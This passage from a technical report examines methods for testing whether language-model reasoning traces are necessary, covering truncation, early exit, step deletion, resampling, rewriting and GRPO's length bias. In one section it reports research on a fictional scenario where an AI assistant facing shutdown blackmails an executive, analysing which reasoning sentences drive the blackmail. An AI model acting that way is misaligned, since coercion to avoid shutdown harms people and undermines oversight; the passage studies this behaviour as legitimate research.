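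The baseline would also help explain Qwen3's large gap from GPT-4o mini. If Qwen3 did nearly as well with no steps as with one, the gap could not come from skill at reading its own style. Another precaution is to let the outside reader decline to answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the model reading the prefixes can reply "N/A" if the reasoning so far does not settle the answer, which gives it less incentive to solve the problem itself.

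Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model answered correctly without reasoning. They also required confidence to rise by at least 0.5 over the trace. These filters remove direct recall, but they also limit the results to questions on which reasoning made a clear difference. An experimenter who wants to describe a whole benchmark should keep the other questions and report them separately.

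### What correct traces leave out

The redundancy ratio covers only traces that end correctly, and averaging it can hide the value of late corrections. In the invented model from the start of the report, checking corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and makes 5 right ones wrong. Suppose each trace has four steps of solution followed by six of checking, and a corrected answer becomes right only at the last step. The ratio is then 60% for the 895 answers that were right all along and zero for the 60 corrected ones, which averages to 56%. The average excludes the 5 answers that checking made wrong. Stopping after the solution would lower accuracy from 95.5% to 90%, even though the average suggests that more than half of the text is unnecessary.

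Dropping wrong traces also tilts the sample towards easier problems. Zhai and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their traces overall, and 42% of R1-Distill-7B's on MATH-500. *Drop the Act* (2026) keeps traces that never yield a right answer and gives them a ratio of zero by convention. An average that includes these zeros combines how often the model fails with how efficiently it reasons, so reporting the number of such traces separately is clearer.

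The most direct remedy is to cut every trace, right or wrong, and see how overall accuracy changes. If *A* is the accuracy with full traces, the accuracy after a cut is

$$A_{\text{cut}} = A\,R + (1 - A)\,C$$

Here *R* is the share of right answers that stay right and *C* is the share of wrong answers that become right.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, measured how R1-Distill-7B's answers on MATH-500 changed when its reasoning was cut short. Over 90% of the right answers stayed right with the first 75% of each trace, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Cutting also turned some wrong answers into right ones, more often when less of the trace was kept. Han and colleagues interpret this to mean that cutting removes misleading reasoning. Some of these corrections may be chance, since a cut gives the model another attempt.

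Those corrections cannot make up for the right answers lost when much of the reasoning is cut. If the model solves 90% of the problems with full traces, losing a quarter of its right answers lowers accuracy by about 22 points, while correcting every wrong answer would raise it by only 10.

These results also show that the average redundancy ratio is a poor guide to where to cut. R1-Distill-7B's traces on MATH-500 were 61% redundant on average, yet removing half of every trace lost about a quarter of the right answers. The part of a trace that is needed ranges from just the opening to nearly everything. One trace in Zhai and colleagues' data, for a problem about converting number bases, needed all 45 of its steps.

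### Stopping without the answer key

Finding the critical prefix requires knowing the correct answer. A stricter test stops the model using a rule that has no access to the correct answer, then compares overall accuracy with that of full traces. This comparison includes traces that end in wrong answers, and lucky hits cannot inflate it. Methods that stop the model this way are called early exit.

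Seeing in hindsight where a model could have stopped reasoning is different from predicting it. Zhai and colleagues applied a crude rule that cut off DeepSeek-R1's stored traces as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This removed 68% of the words but reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate number before it finishes the calculation.

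Probes do better. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, in this case to predict whether the answer has settled. Datta and colleagues used one to cut about 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe that cut 39% of the reasoning tokens on MATH-500 while keeping 89% of the full accuracy. When they waited for five positive predictions in a row, it cut 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

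An experimenter can also look for the answer in the finished trace instead of forcing one. After simple text matching gave many false positives, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, had a reasoning model mark where the final answer first appeared in each trace. They then trained a probe on these positions, and it shortened reasoning by 14–55% on average across four benchmarks. Reading the trace avoids disturbing the model with a forced stop, but it misses cases where the model could have answered before it wrote the answer down.

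### Reasoning that continues after the cut

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker does not always end the reasoning. In September 2026, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, reported how often four models carried on. They used two early-exit methods to choose the cut. DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops when three trial answers in a row agree. After the cut, the models could write freely. Koh and colleagues counted the answers in which a model later wrote the marker again, a sign that it had resumed its reasoning:

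| Model | Resumed reasoning, DEER | Resumed reasoning, DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

These are averages over five benchmarks. When the models ended their reasoning themselves, they never wrote a second marker.

Models resumed reasoning more often when the cut removed more of the trace. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500 with DEER, the rate was low when the cut removed less than 20% of the trace, but about 40% when it removed more than 90%. This complicates measuring critical prefixes, because the shortest prefixes are the most likely to trigger more reasoning. The amount of resumed text also rose with the number of tokens removed (correlation 0.67), as if the model were replacing the missing reasoning.

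The resumed reasoning improved accuracy. Koh and colleagues suppressed much of it by increasing R1-Distill-14B's attention to the inserted marker. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had resumed reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Without a limit on the answer, an experimenter would have credited those extra correct answers to the short prefix.

The total savings can also be smaller than the cut in reasoning suggests. DEER cut QwQ's average reasoning length by 44%, from 4,868 tokens to 2,707. But the text after the marker grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%.

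Even an empty reasoning section may not give a true no-reasoning baseline. When Koh and colleagues gave QwQ an empty section, it resumed reasoning in 60% of its answers. The answers averaged 4,794 tokens, nearly as long as its usual reasoning, and 79.7% of them were right.

As with the forced baseline in the previous section, the remedy is to begin the answer for the model and limit the answer's length. Zhai and colleagues ended their prompt inside an opened answer box and allowed 64 tokens, so resumed reasoning probably had little effect on their figures. In Koh and colleagues' tests, adding a phrase that announced the answer just before the marker reduced R1-Distill-14B's rate from 16.3% to 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy.

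Discarding answers where the model resumes reasoning is riskier. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* does this, with a limit of 16 tokens at the intermediate cuts. Models resume more often when they do not yet have the right answer. On MATH-500, QwQ resumed in 77% of cases where DEER's trial answer was wrong. Discarding answers where the model resumes therefore makes short prefixes look more sufficient than they are. It is better to count them as unanswered at that cut and report their number.

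### Answers in the wrong format

A forced stop can also make reasoning look more necessary than it is. In *ThinkLess*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker at different points in a model's reasoning and found that accuracy fell when they inserted it early. But many of the answers were correct and only in the wrong form. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the model gave the value "18" instead of the option's letter, and the grading program marked it wrong.

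A short instruction about the format recovered some of the loss. In the table, the model receives the marker at the very start of its reasoning:

| Model and benchmark | Full reasoning | Marker at the start | Marker and format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 71.9% | 65.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 60.9% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | 81.4% | 76.0% | 76.4% |

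On BIG-Bench Hard, the instruction restored all of Llama's lost accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it restored less than half for the smaller Qwen model and very little for the larger one, so format was only part of the problem.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models had compressed their reasoning into their internal state. The instruction may have repaired the format, but the experiment doesn't show that the models did without visible reasoning. Their answers after the marker averaged more than 200 tokens on every benchmark, and over 1,800 in one case, which leaves plenty of room for ordinary written working.

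A token limit that is too tight can also cut answers off. Koh and colleagues allowed 30 tokens for trial answers on MATH-500, where the answer can be a long formula, but only 2 on multiple-choice questions.

Forcing an answer at *k* = *N* tests whether forcing itself lowers accuracy. The model has its complete trace at that point, so forced answers should be as accurate as normal ones. If they are less accurate, the prompt, the token limit or the grading is at fault.

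### Checklist

1. Use new questions where possible, and keep both right and wrong traces.
2. Include a cut at zero steps, and report separately the questions the model already solves there.
3. Include a cut after the last step, and check that forced answers are as accurate there as normal ones.
4. State the answer format in the prompt, begin the answer for the model, and accept equivalent forms of the right answer.
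5. Limit the forced answer to the length that a bare answer needs. Count every token after the cut, and treat resumed reasoning as no answer.
6. Sample several answers at each cut.
7. Require accuracy to stay high at all later cuts, and confirm the chosen cut with new samples.
8. Report overall accuracy at each cut, along with the share of right answers lost and wrong answers corrected.
9. Give results by difficulty, and show how critical prefixes vary between traces as well as their average.
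10. Before calling the later text dispensable in use, test a stopping rule that does not know the answer.

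## Deleting or rewriting parts of the reasoning

Cutting off the end of a trace shows how much of the beginning the model needs. It can't show whether a particular step matters, because each cut also removes everything after it. Suppose a model needs only steps 3 and 18 of a 20-step trace. The critical prefix is 18 steps long, so the redundancy ratio is only 10%, although 18 of the 20 steps are unnecessary. The experimenter has to remove steps from the middle and leave the rest in place to discover this.

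The result of deleting a step depends on whether the model may keep reasoning afterwards. If it must answer at once, the test shows whether the remaining text is enough. If it may keep reasoning, it can write the missing step again, so a step that it always rebuilds will look dispensable even though the model still carries it out.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the model does next |
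|---|---|---|
| Single-step deletion | Removes one step from a finished trace | Answers at once |
| Pruning predictable steps | Removes the steps the model was most certain about | Answers at once |
| Removing a failed branch | Removes an abandoned attempt and everything after it | Continues reasoning |
| Resampling | Removes a sentence and everything after it | Writes a new sentence and continues |
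| Controlled rewriting | Rewords the reasoning at a different length | Answers at once |

### One step at a time

In the appendix of *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai and colleagues removed each step of a correct trace in turn, keeping the others, and checked whether the answer was still right. They call a step critical if removing it makes the answer wrong.

| Model | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Critical steps, GSM8K |
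|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 of 743 (8.3%) | 0 of 698 (0.0%) |
| QwQ-32B | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) | 38 of 1,240 (3.0%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) | 76 of 856 (8.9%) |
| All four | 80 of 8,507 (0.9%) | 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) |

More than 90% of steps were dispensable in every case. The differences between models are hard to interpret because DeepSeek-R1 has the highest share of dispensable steps on one benchmark and the lowest on the other. Judging by the models' average trace lengths, each figure comes from only about 35 to 60 traces.

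Steps that can be deleted one at a time can't always be deleted together, so it doesn't follow that 90% of a trace could go. In the trace for 17 × 24, the number 408 appears in the solution, the check and the restatement. Deleting any one of them leaves the answer in the other two, so each counts as dispensable in the test. If all three were deleted, the model would have to do the multiplication itself.

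Another test in the same appendix suggests that this happened often. Zhai and colleagues gave a judge model only the last steps of 120 correct MATH-500 traces from each model. When the judge saw only the last 5% of the steps, it gave the right answer for every QwQ trace and for at least 96% of the DeepSeek-R1 traces. An experimenter could therefore delete almost any earlier step without hiding the answer.

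### When the text states the answer

Garcia examined this problem in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using errors instead of deletions. The solutions supplied with GSM8K end in a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia put mistakes into the first, middle or last third of these solutions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and had Qwen 2.5-3B read them and answer. Mistakes in the last third reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%, but mistakes in the first or middle third did not reduce it.

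Mistakes in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the answer sentence was present, but by only 4 when Garcia removed it and kept the reasoning. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the 76-point drop does not show that the last third contains the decisive calculation. This is an example of the answer-placement confound, in which a test meant to locate useful reasoning picks out the place where the answer is stated.

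A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The effect was much weaker in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The models were given GSM8K's solutions, so they may have relied on the answer line more or less than they would in their own traces.

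Garcia recommends three controls: measuring accuracy from the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the text, and testing every part of the reasoning instead of only one. In deletion tests, it also makes sense to mask the final answer wherever it appears in the trace, since reasoning models often repeat it.

### Random deletion as the baseline

Traces contain so much repetition that deleting a large amount of text often barely reduces accuracy. A small drop after deleting "redundant" steps is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, which is to delete randomly chosen steps from the same traces until the same number of tokens has been removed.

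Suppose a model solves 90% of 1,000 problems, and a method marks steps containing 30% of its tokens as redundant. Removing them lowers accuracy to 88%, while removing a random 30% lowers it to 87%. The random deletion shows that removing almost any 30% would lower accuracy by about as much, and that choosing the steps carefully kept accuracy just 1 point higher. Without this comparison, the 2-point loss would look like good evidence that the method finds useless text.

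Even that one-point difference may be chance. If the two deletions give different results on 50 problems, the model answers 30 of them correctly after the careful deletion and the other 20 after the random one. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five. These traces do tolerate the loss of 30% of their tokens fairly well, but the experimenter can't call the marked steps useless, because removing them still lowered the score by 2 points. If random deletion had lowered it by 20 points, the same 2-point loss would have been strong evidence for the method.

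Researchers should repeat the random draw several times and treat the final answer the same way in both deletions. If one deletion removes the last line of the trace more often than the other, the comparison again measures where the answer appears.

### Predictable steps

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, proposed deleting the steps that the model was most certain about when it wrote them. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero if the model gives one token a probability of 100% and rises as it spreads probability over more tokens. The entropy of a step *S* is the sum over its tokens *t*:

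$$H(S) = -\sum_{t \in S}\,\sum_{w} p_t(w)\log_2 p_t(w)$$

Here *p*_t(*w*) is the probability the model gave to the word *w* at token *t*. Li and colleagues prove that the information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed the step's entropy. They infer that low-entropy steps are probably redundant.

The proof concerns information, which is different from computation. The sum of 340 and 68 adds no information to a text that already contains both numbers, because it follows from them. But a model may still need to write down 408 before using it.

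In the main experiment, Li and colleagues replaced steps in R1-Distill-7B's traces with a skip marker and made the model answer immediately. On 50 problems, accuracy held until they had removed 80% of the steps, starting with those with the lowest entropy. Removing steps at random greatly reduced accuracy.

But this control matched the number of steps, not the number of tokens. On MATH-500 and AIME, the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only 27% to 45% of the tokens, depending on the model. A random 80% of steps contains about 80% of the tokens on average, so the random condition probably removed around twice as much text. Adding up entropy over tokens favours this outcome, because short steps get low totals. (Li and colleagues also define an average per token, but their description of the pruning refers to the sum.)

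Accuracy was less consistent on harder problems. With 80% of the steps removed, R1-Distill-7B stayed at 88.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 63.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024. The 14-billion-parameter version lost about 7 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each drop amounts to only two problems and may be chance, but the drops are too large to support a claim that deleting the steps had no effect on accuracy.

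*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. The researchers kept between 1% and 90% of each trace from six models, and again made the model answer immediately. On AIME 2025 and ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, keeping the high-entropy sentences, as Li and colleagues recommend, did worse on average than keeping random ones for all six models, though some of the differences on ZebraLogic were tiny. Keeping the low-entropy sentences gave no consistent advantage either.

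Random deletion reduced accuracy surprisingly little. When the researchers deleted at least half of gpt-oss-20b's tokens on AIME 2025, random selection preserved 78% to 90% of the full accuracy, compared with 60% to 89% for high-entropy selection and 40% to 79% for low-entropy selection. The study doesn't exactly repeat Li and colleagues' experiment, because it used other models and left no skip markers, which Li and colleagues had found to help when they removed a lot of text. Still, it removes most of the support for using entropy to decide which parts of a trace can be deleted.

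The researchers also selected single tokens instead of sentences. Keeping low-entropy tokens did beat keeping random ones, but only in mathematics. The advantage came from digits, which are easy to predict because there are only ten of them. When they excluded numbers, low-entropy tokens did worse than random ones.

In a final variant, the researchers let the model read the whole trace, then deleted most of the tokens but kept the internal states the model had computed for the rest. Keeping only number tokens, which made up 10% to 20% of the trace, almost restored full accuracy on AIME 2025. The deleted text may still have been necessary, because the model had used it to compute the states that were kept.

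### Checks, restatements and abandoned attempts

An experimenter can also label each sentence by its function and delete all sentences of one type. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 20 traces. Calculation made up 33% of the sentences, recalling facts 20%, planning 16%, and expressing doubt or backtracking 14%. Because some types are much more common than others, each deletion needs to be compared with a random deletion of the same length.

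Restatements are the easiest type to test, as long as the original statement stays in the text. Checks are harder because when a check finds an error, the rest of the trace uses the corrected result, so deleting only the check leaves its benefit in place. In the invented model from the start of the report, checking corrects 60 of 1,000 answers. Deleting the checks but keeping the restatements that follow would preserve all 60 corrections and make the checks look worthless. The experimenter also has to delete the later text that depends on the check.

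After studying the failed-step fraction in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng and colleagues tested how abandoned attempts affect the reasoning that follows. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, and used Claude 3.7 to find where failed branches began. The models then continued from three versions of each trace: one cut at the end of a failed branch, one cut at its start, and one cut at its start with a short summary of the failure added. The researchers did this for the first and last failed branch of each trace and generated eight continuations per version, for a total of 11,520.

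| Model | Failed branch | Accuracy with the branch | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so tokens can be harmful as well as useful or idle. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias a model after the model has backtracked. The results with summaries give this some support, since gpt-oss-120B scored 7 points lower when the first failed attempt was merely mentioned than when it was left out.

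The choice of traces probably exaggerates the harm, because all the traces ended in a wrong answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts at some point in a problem leave it with a 40% chance of success, and the other half with a 10% chance. Starting again from before the attempt gives it a 25% chance, so the attempts do no harm on average. But 60% of the traces that end wrong contain the worse kind of attempt. Their average chance after the attempt is 22%, so removing the attempt appears to raise the chance by 3 points. In the traces that end right, the same edit would appear to lower the chance by 9 points.

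A fairer experiment would edit both correct and incorrect traces. It would also rewind by the same number of tokens at points without a failed branch, to measure how much of the gain comes from restarting alone. Feng and colleagues report neither control.

### Resampling from a sentence onward

Resampling lets the model itself replace the missing text. To test sentence *i*, the experimenter keeps the sentences before it and has the model write a new sentence *i* and everything that follows, many times over. The answers are then compared with those from runs that keep the original sentence. Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of a sentence as

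$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})\,\|\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical, and grows as they become more different. The researchers count only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, as measured by a separate language model. A sentence with a high divergence may make the right answer more likely or less likely, so a test of whether reasoning is useful should also report the change in accuracy.

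The experiment used a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 14 billion parameters and ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It covered one right and one wrong trace per problem, with 100 runs for every sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that calculated or recalled facts.

Forcing an answer after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A calculation often settles the answer, so the forced answer changes after it. But once the model has chosen a plan, it would usually do the calculation anyway, so replacing one sentence of the calculation makes little difference.

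In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was at first heading toward 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

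Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence in one trace takes about 14,400 continuations. The findings on sentence types come from only 20 traces.

#### Content that comes back

Replacing a sentence once underestimates its effect if the model writes the same thing again later. If the model restores a deleted check in nine runs out of ten, only the tenth run shows what happens without the check. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the deleted content stopped reappearing, and measured the effect only in runs where it never returned.

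They tried this on four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant, about to be shut down, can blackmail an executive. When they replaced a sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they removed a sentence's content so that it did not reappear later, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

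Counting only the runs in which a deleted check never returns could make checking look less useful than it is, because those may be the runs that went smoothly and gave the model no reason to check.

### Rewriting the same reasoning at two lengths

Deleting part of a trace always removes content as well as length. In a second experiment, alongside their same-plan pairs, Wang and Reid tried to change only the length. They converted each trace into a computation graph, in which each calculation is a node and arrows show which results are used in which later calculations. A model then wrote concise and verbose versions that were supposed to have the same graph. For a problem about toys, the concise version might be "6 + 8 = 14", and the verbose version might be a sentence about a boy who has six toys and gets eight more.

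Wang and Reid hid the numbers in both versions, so the model could not copy the answer, and made it answer immediately. They tested four models on eight benchmarks. The verbose versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points.

The size of the gain depended on the validator used to decide whether two versions were equivalent. One validator was a small statistical classifier based on the graph, and the other was a language model. Estimates with the classifier were three to four times as large as those with the language model. On GSM8K, the four models' results ranged from +2.1 to +6.9 points with the classifier and from −1.9 to +2.7 with the language model.

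The validators disagreed because they favoured different styles. On the arithmetic benchmarks, the classifier accepted verbose versions 18 to 32 points less often than concise ones, while the language model accepted them 2 to 34 points more often. The two estimates therefore come from different selections of text. When Wang and Reid used only the versions both validators accepted, the effects shrank by about half.

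They also report that verbose versions did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, according to at least one validator. That criterion is generous, because about 21 of the 32 would pass if every result were an independent coin toss, even though only 20 combinations had two validators. The individual gains with narrow confidence intervals are better evidence than the count.

Hiding the numbers also removes more information from terse reasoning than from verbose reasoning. "6 + 8 = 14" becomes a row of placeholders, while the verbose sentence still mentions toys that someone had and acquired. In a stricter test with every number hidden, the verbose versions' median advantage was 3.24 times as large. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the words left visible, and that part would disappear in ordinary use. Wang and Reid also shortened models' own reasoning from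 about 300 words to 27 while preserving the graph, and found no detectable loss on 300 problems, though a sample that size could easily miss a loss of 2 points.

### Text the model would not have written

Deleting, inserting or rewriting parts of the reasoning gives the model off-distribution text. If accuracy then falls, the content may have mattered, or the unusual text may have lowered accuracy by itself. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the edit.

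Macar and colleagues compared both kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. The effects were much larger when the model itself had produced the sentence at that point during resampling, and in some cases these insertions eliminated the behaviour.

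In mathematics, by contrast, handwritten sentences failed to affect the next few lines of reasoning only 9% of the time, compared with 32% for the model's own sentences. So unnatural text doesn't always lead to an underestimate, and experimenters can't correct for it by a fixed amount.

Wang and Reid checked 335 of their verbose rewrites by comparing the first token of each with what the model would have written. The token never matched, even when the same model had written the rewrite in response to a different prompt. The rewrites therefore began unnaturally for the model, though their later sentences may have been more typical.

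An edit that looks harmless can lower accuracy by itself. In one version of the answer-line test, Garcia replaced the answer sentence with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers, and its accuracy fell to 6% before Garcia had introduced any mistakes into the reasoning.

A sham edit can show whether the editing procedure itself lowers accuracy. The experimenter replaces some sentences with others that the model wrote at the same point and that mean the same thing, then rejoins the text exactly as in the real deletion. Accuracy should stay the same. If it falls, the experimenter has to fix the procedure before attributing any loss to the missing steps.

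## Testing whether the training loss makes answers longer

Cutting or editing a trace can show that part of it is padding, but not why training produced the padding. One possible cause is the loss, the formula that converts rewards into changes to the model's parameters. An experimenter can test this by training the same model again with a different loss.

### The length term in GRPO

For a question with *G* sampled answers, GRPO adjusts the model to increase

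$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The first sum runs over the answers *i* and the second over the tokens *t* of each answer. |*o*_i| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and *A*_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping stops a token's term from contributing to the gradient once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction. Many versions also subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model.

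The ratio starts at 1, so each token in answer *i* at first receives a push of *A*_i/|*o*_i|, ignoring the factor 1/*G* that all the answers share. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, their tokens receive pushes of −0.01 and −0.001, so the update discourages the long answer a tenth as much per token as the short one. If the right answers have the same two lengths, the update encourages the short one ten times as much per token as the long one.

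Two well-known alternatives change the divisor. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides by a constant such as the generation cap. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. With the shared factor 1/*G* taken out, that is the same as dividing by the group's average length, here 550 tokens:

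| Answer | GRPO: own length | Dr. GRPO: constant of 1,000 | DAPO: group's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 | +0.0018 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.0018 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.0018 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.0018 |

(Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the table ignores.)

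Practitioners still disagree about which divisor is biased. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, attributes the bias to weighting all tokens equally, and recommends averaging within each answer if answers get longer. Equal weighting does give a long answer more total influence. With a constant divisor of 1,000, the pushes on the long wrong answer add up to −1 and those on the short one to −0.1.

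The way to settle this is to ask which update increases the expected reward. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of the expected reward is a plain sum over tokens:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(o_t)\Big]$$

Here *R* is the reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(*o*_t) is the policy's probability for token *t*. The formula doesn't divide by length. Dividing by a constant would only rescale the sum, but dividing by the answer's length |*o*_i| changes the goal, as if each answer's score were *A*_i/|*o*_i|. A wrong answer with *A*_i = −1 would then score −0.01 at 100 tokens but −0.001 at 1,000, so the guide's advice would introduce the bias it is meant to remove.

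DAPO's divisor treats all answers to one question alike, but it gives each token less weight on questions where the answers are long.

### Rerunning the training

The control is to train twice from the same model, changing only the divisor and keeping the questions, learning rate, generation cap and number of updates the same. A new divisor can change the overall size of the updates, so the experimenter should choose the constant to keep their typical size similar. The experimenter should also repeat both runs with different random seeds.

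The experimenter has to track the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, because comparing reward and average length can miss the effect. GRPO's positive and negative advantages have totals of equal size (6.9 each when 4 of 16 answers are right), so the pressure to shorten right answers and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones can offset each other in the average. If half the answers are right, and right answers shrink from 500 tokens to 400 while wrong ones grow from 700 to 800, the average stays at 600.

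Wrong answers can also get longer because the model has learned to solve the easier questions and now fails only on the hard ones. Comparing the two runs at the same accuracy on a fixed set of questions reduces this problem.

### The experiments of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. They trained it on competition problems from MATH and evaluated it on five mathematics benchmarks.

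Answers grew longer as reward rose under both losses. With GRPO, they kept growing even after the gains in reward had slowed, which Dr. GRPO prevented. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. So some, but not all, of the growth under GRPO was an artifact of the loss.

The experiment does not show whether the growth in length that remained under Dr. GRPO was useful computation. The model may instead have been recovering from an unfamiliar prompt. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek's prompt template, which lowered the average accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 33.1% to 7.9% before any training. Some of the early rise in reward, and perhaps in length, could be the model regaining an ability it already had.

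Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison changed two things at once. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. It multiplies the advantage by 4.1 when 1 of 16 answers is right, and by 2 when half are right. Since hard questions tend to get long answers, this term could affect length too. A stricter test would remove the two terms one at a time.

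In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B, a model weak at mathematics, and first trained it further on mathematical text. Its accuracy and answer length then rose together under GRPO, much like the DeepSeek-R1-Zero curves, but length grew much less under Dr. GRPO. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that training had taught Llama to benefit from long reasoning.

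Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in five open-source codebases for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm: trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's formula, as they write it, sums over an answer's tokens, but the code averaged over them. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where every text fills the same fixed length, so averaging only divides by a constant.

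SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero are attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and their developers also reported that answers grew longer. Their code contained the same bias, so these results are weak evidence that answers grow without it. Code can also change between versions, so an experimenter has to check which version produced a given run. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that verl averages over all tokens by default.

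Nobody has repeated the full DeepSeek-R1-Zero run with a corrected loss. The experiments on small models show that GRPO's divisor can lengthen answers, but not how much of DeepSeek's length curve the divisor explains.

### Effects on accuracy

A corrected divisor does not reliably make the model more accurate. *DAPO* changed the divisor because GRPO learned too little from good long answers and penalised too little the gibberish and repetition common in very long ones. Adding the new divisor to its recipe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, though the paper reports steadier training and healthier growth in length. The recipe already penalised answers longer than 16,384 tokens, so there may have been less bias left to correct.

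*Learning When to Think* (2026) uses the same divisor to train a model that chooses between brief and long reasoning. GRPO's divisor would give weaker updates to tokens written in the long mode, although the hardest problems require that mode.

Huang and colleagues changed only the averaging rule and kept the other settings fixed. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, and compared GRPO's rule and DAPO's rule with their own "balanced" one. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks:

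| Model and training set | Own length (GRPO) | All tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
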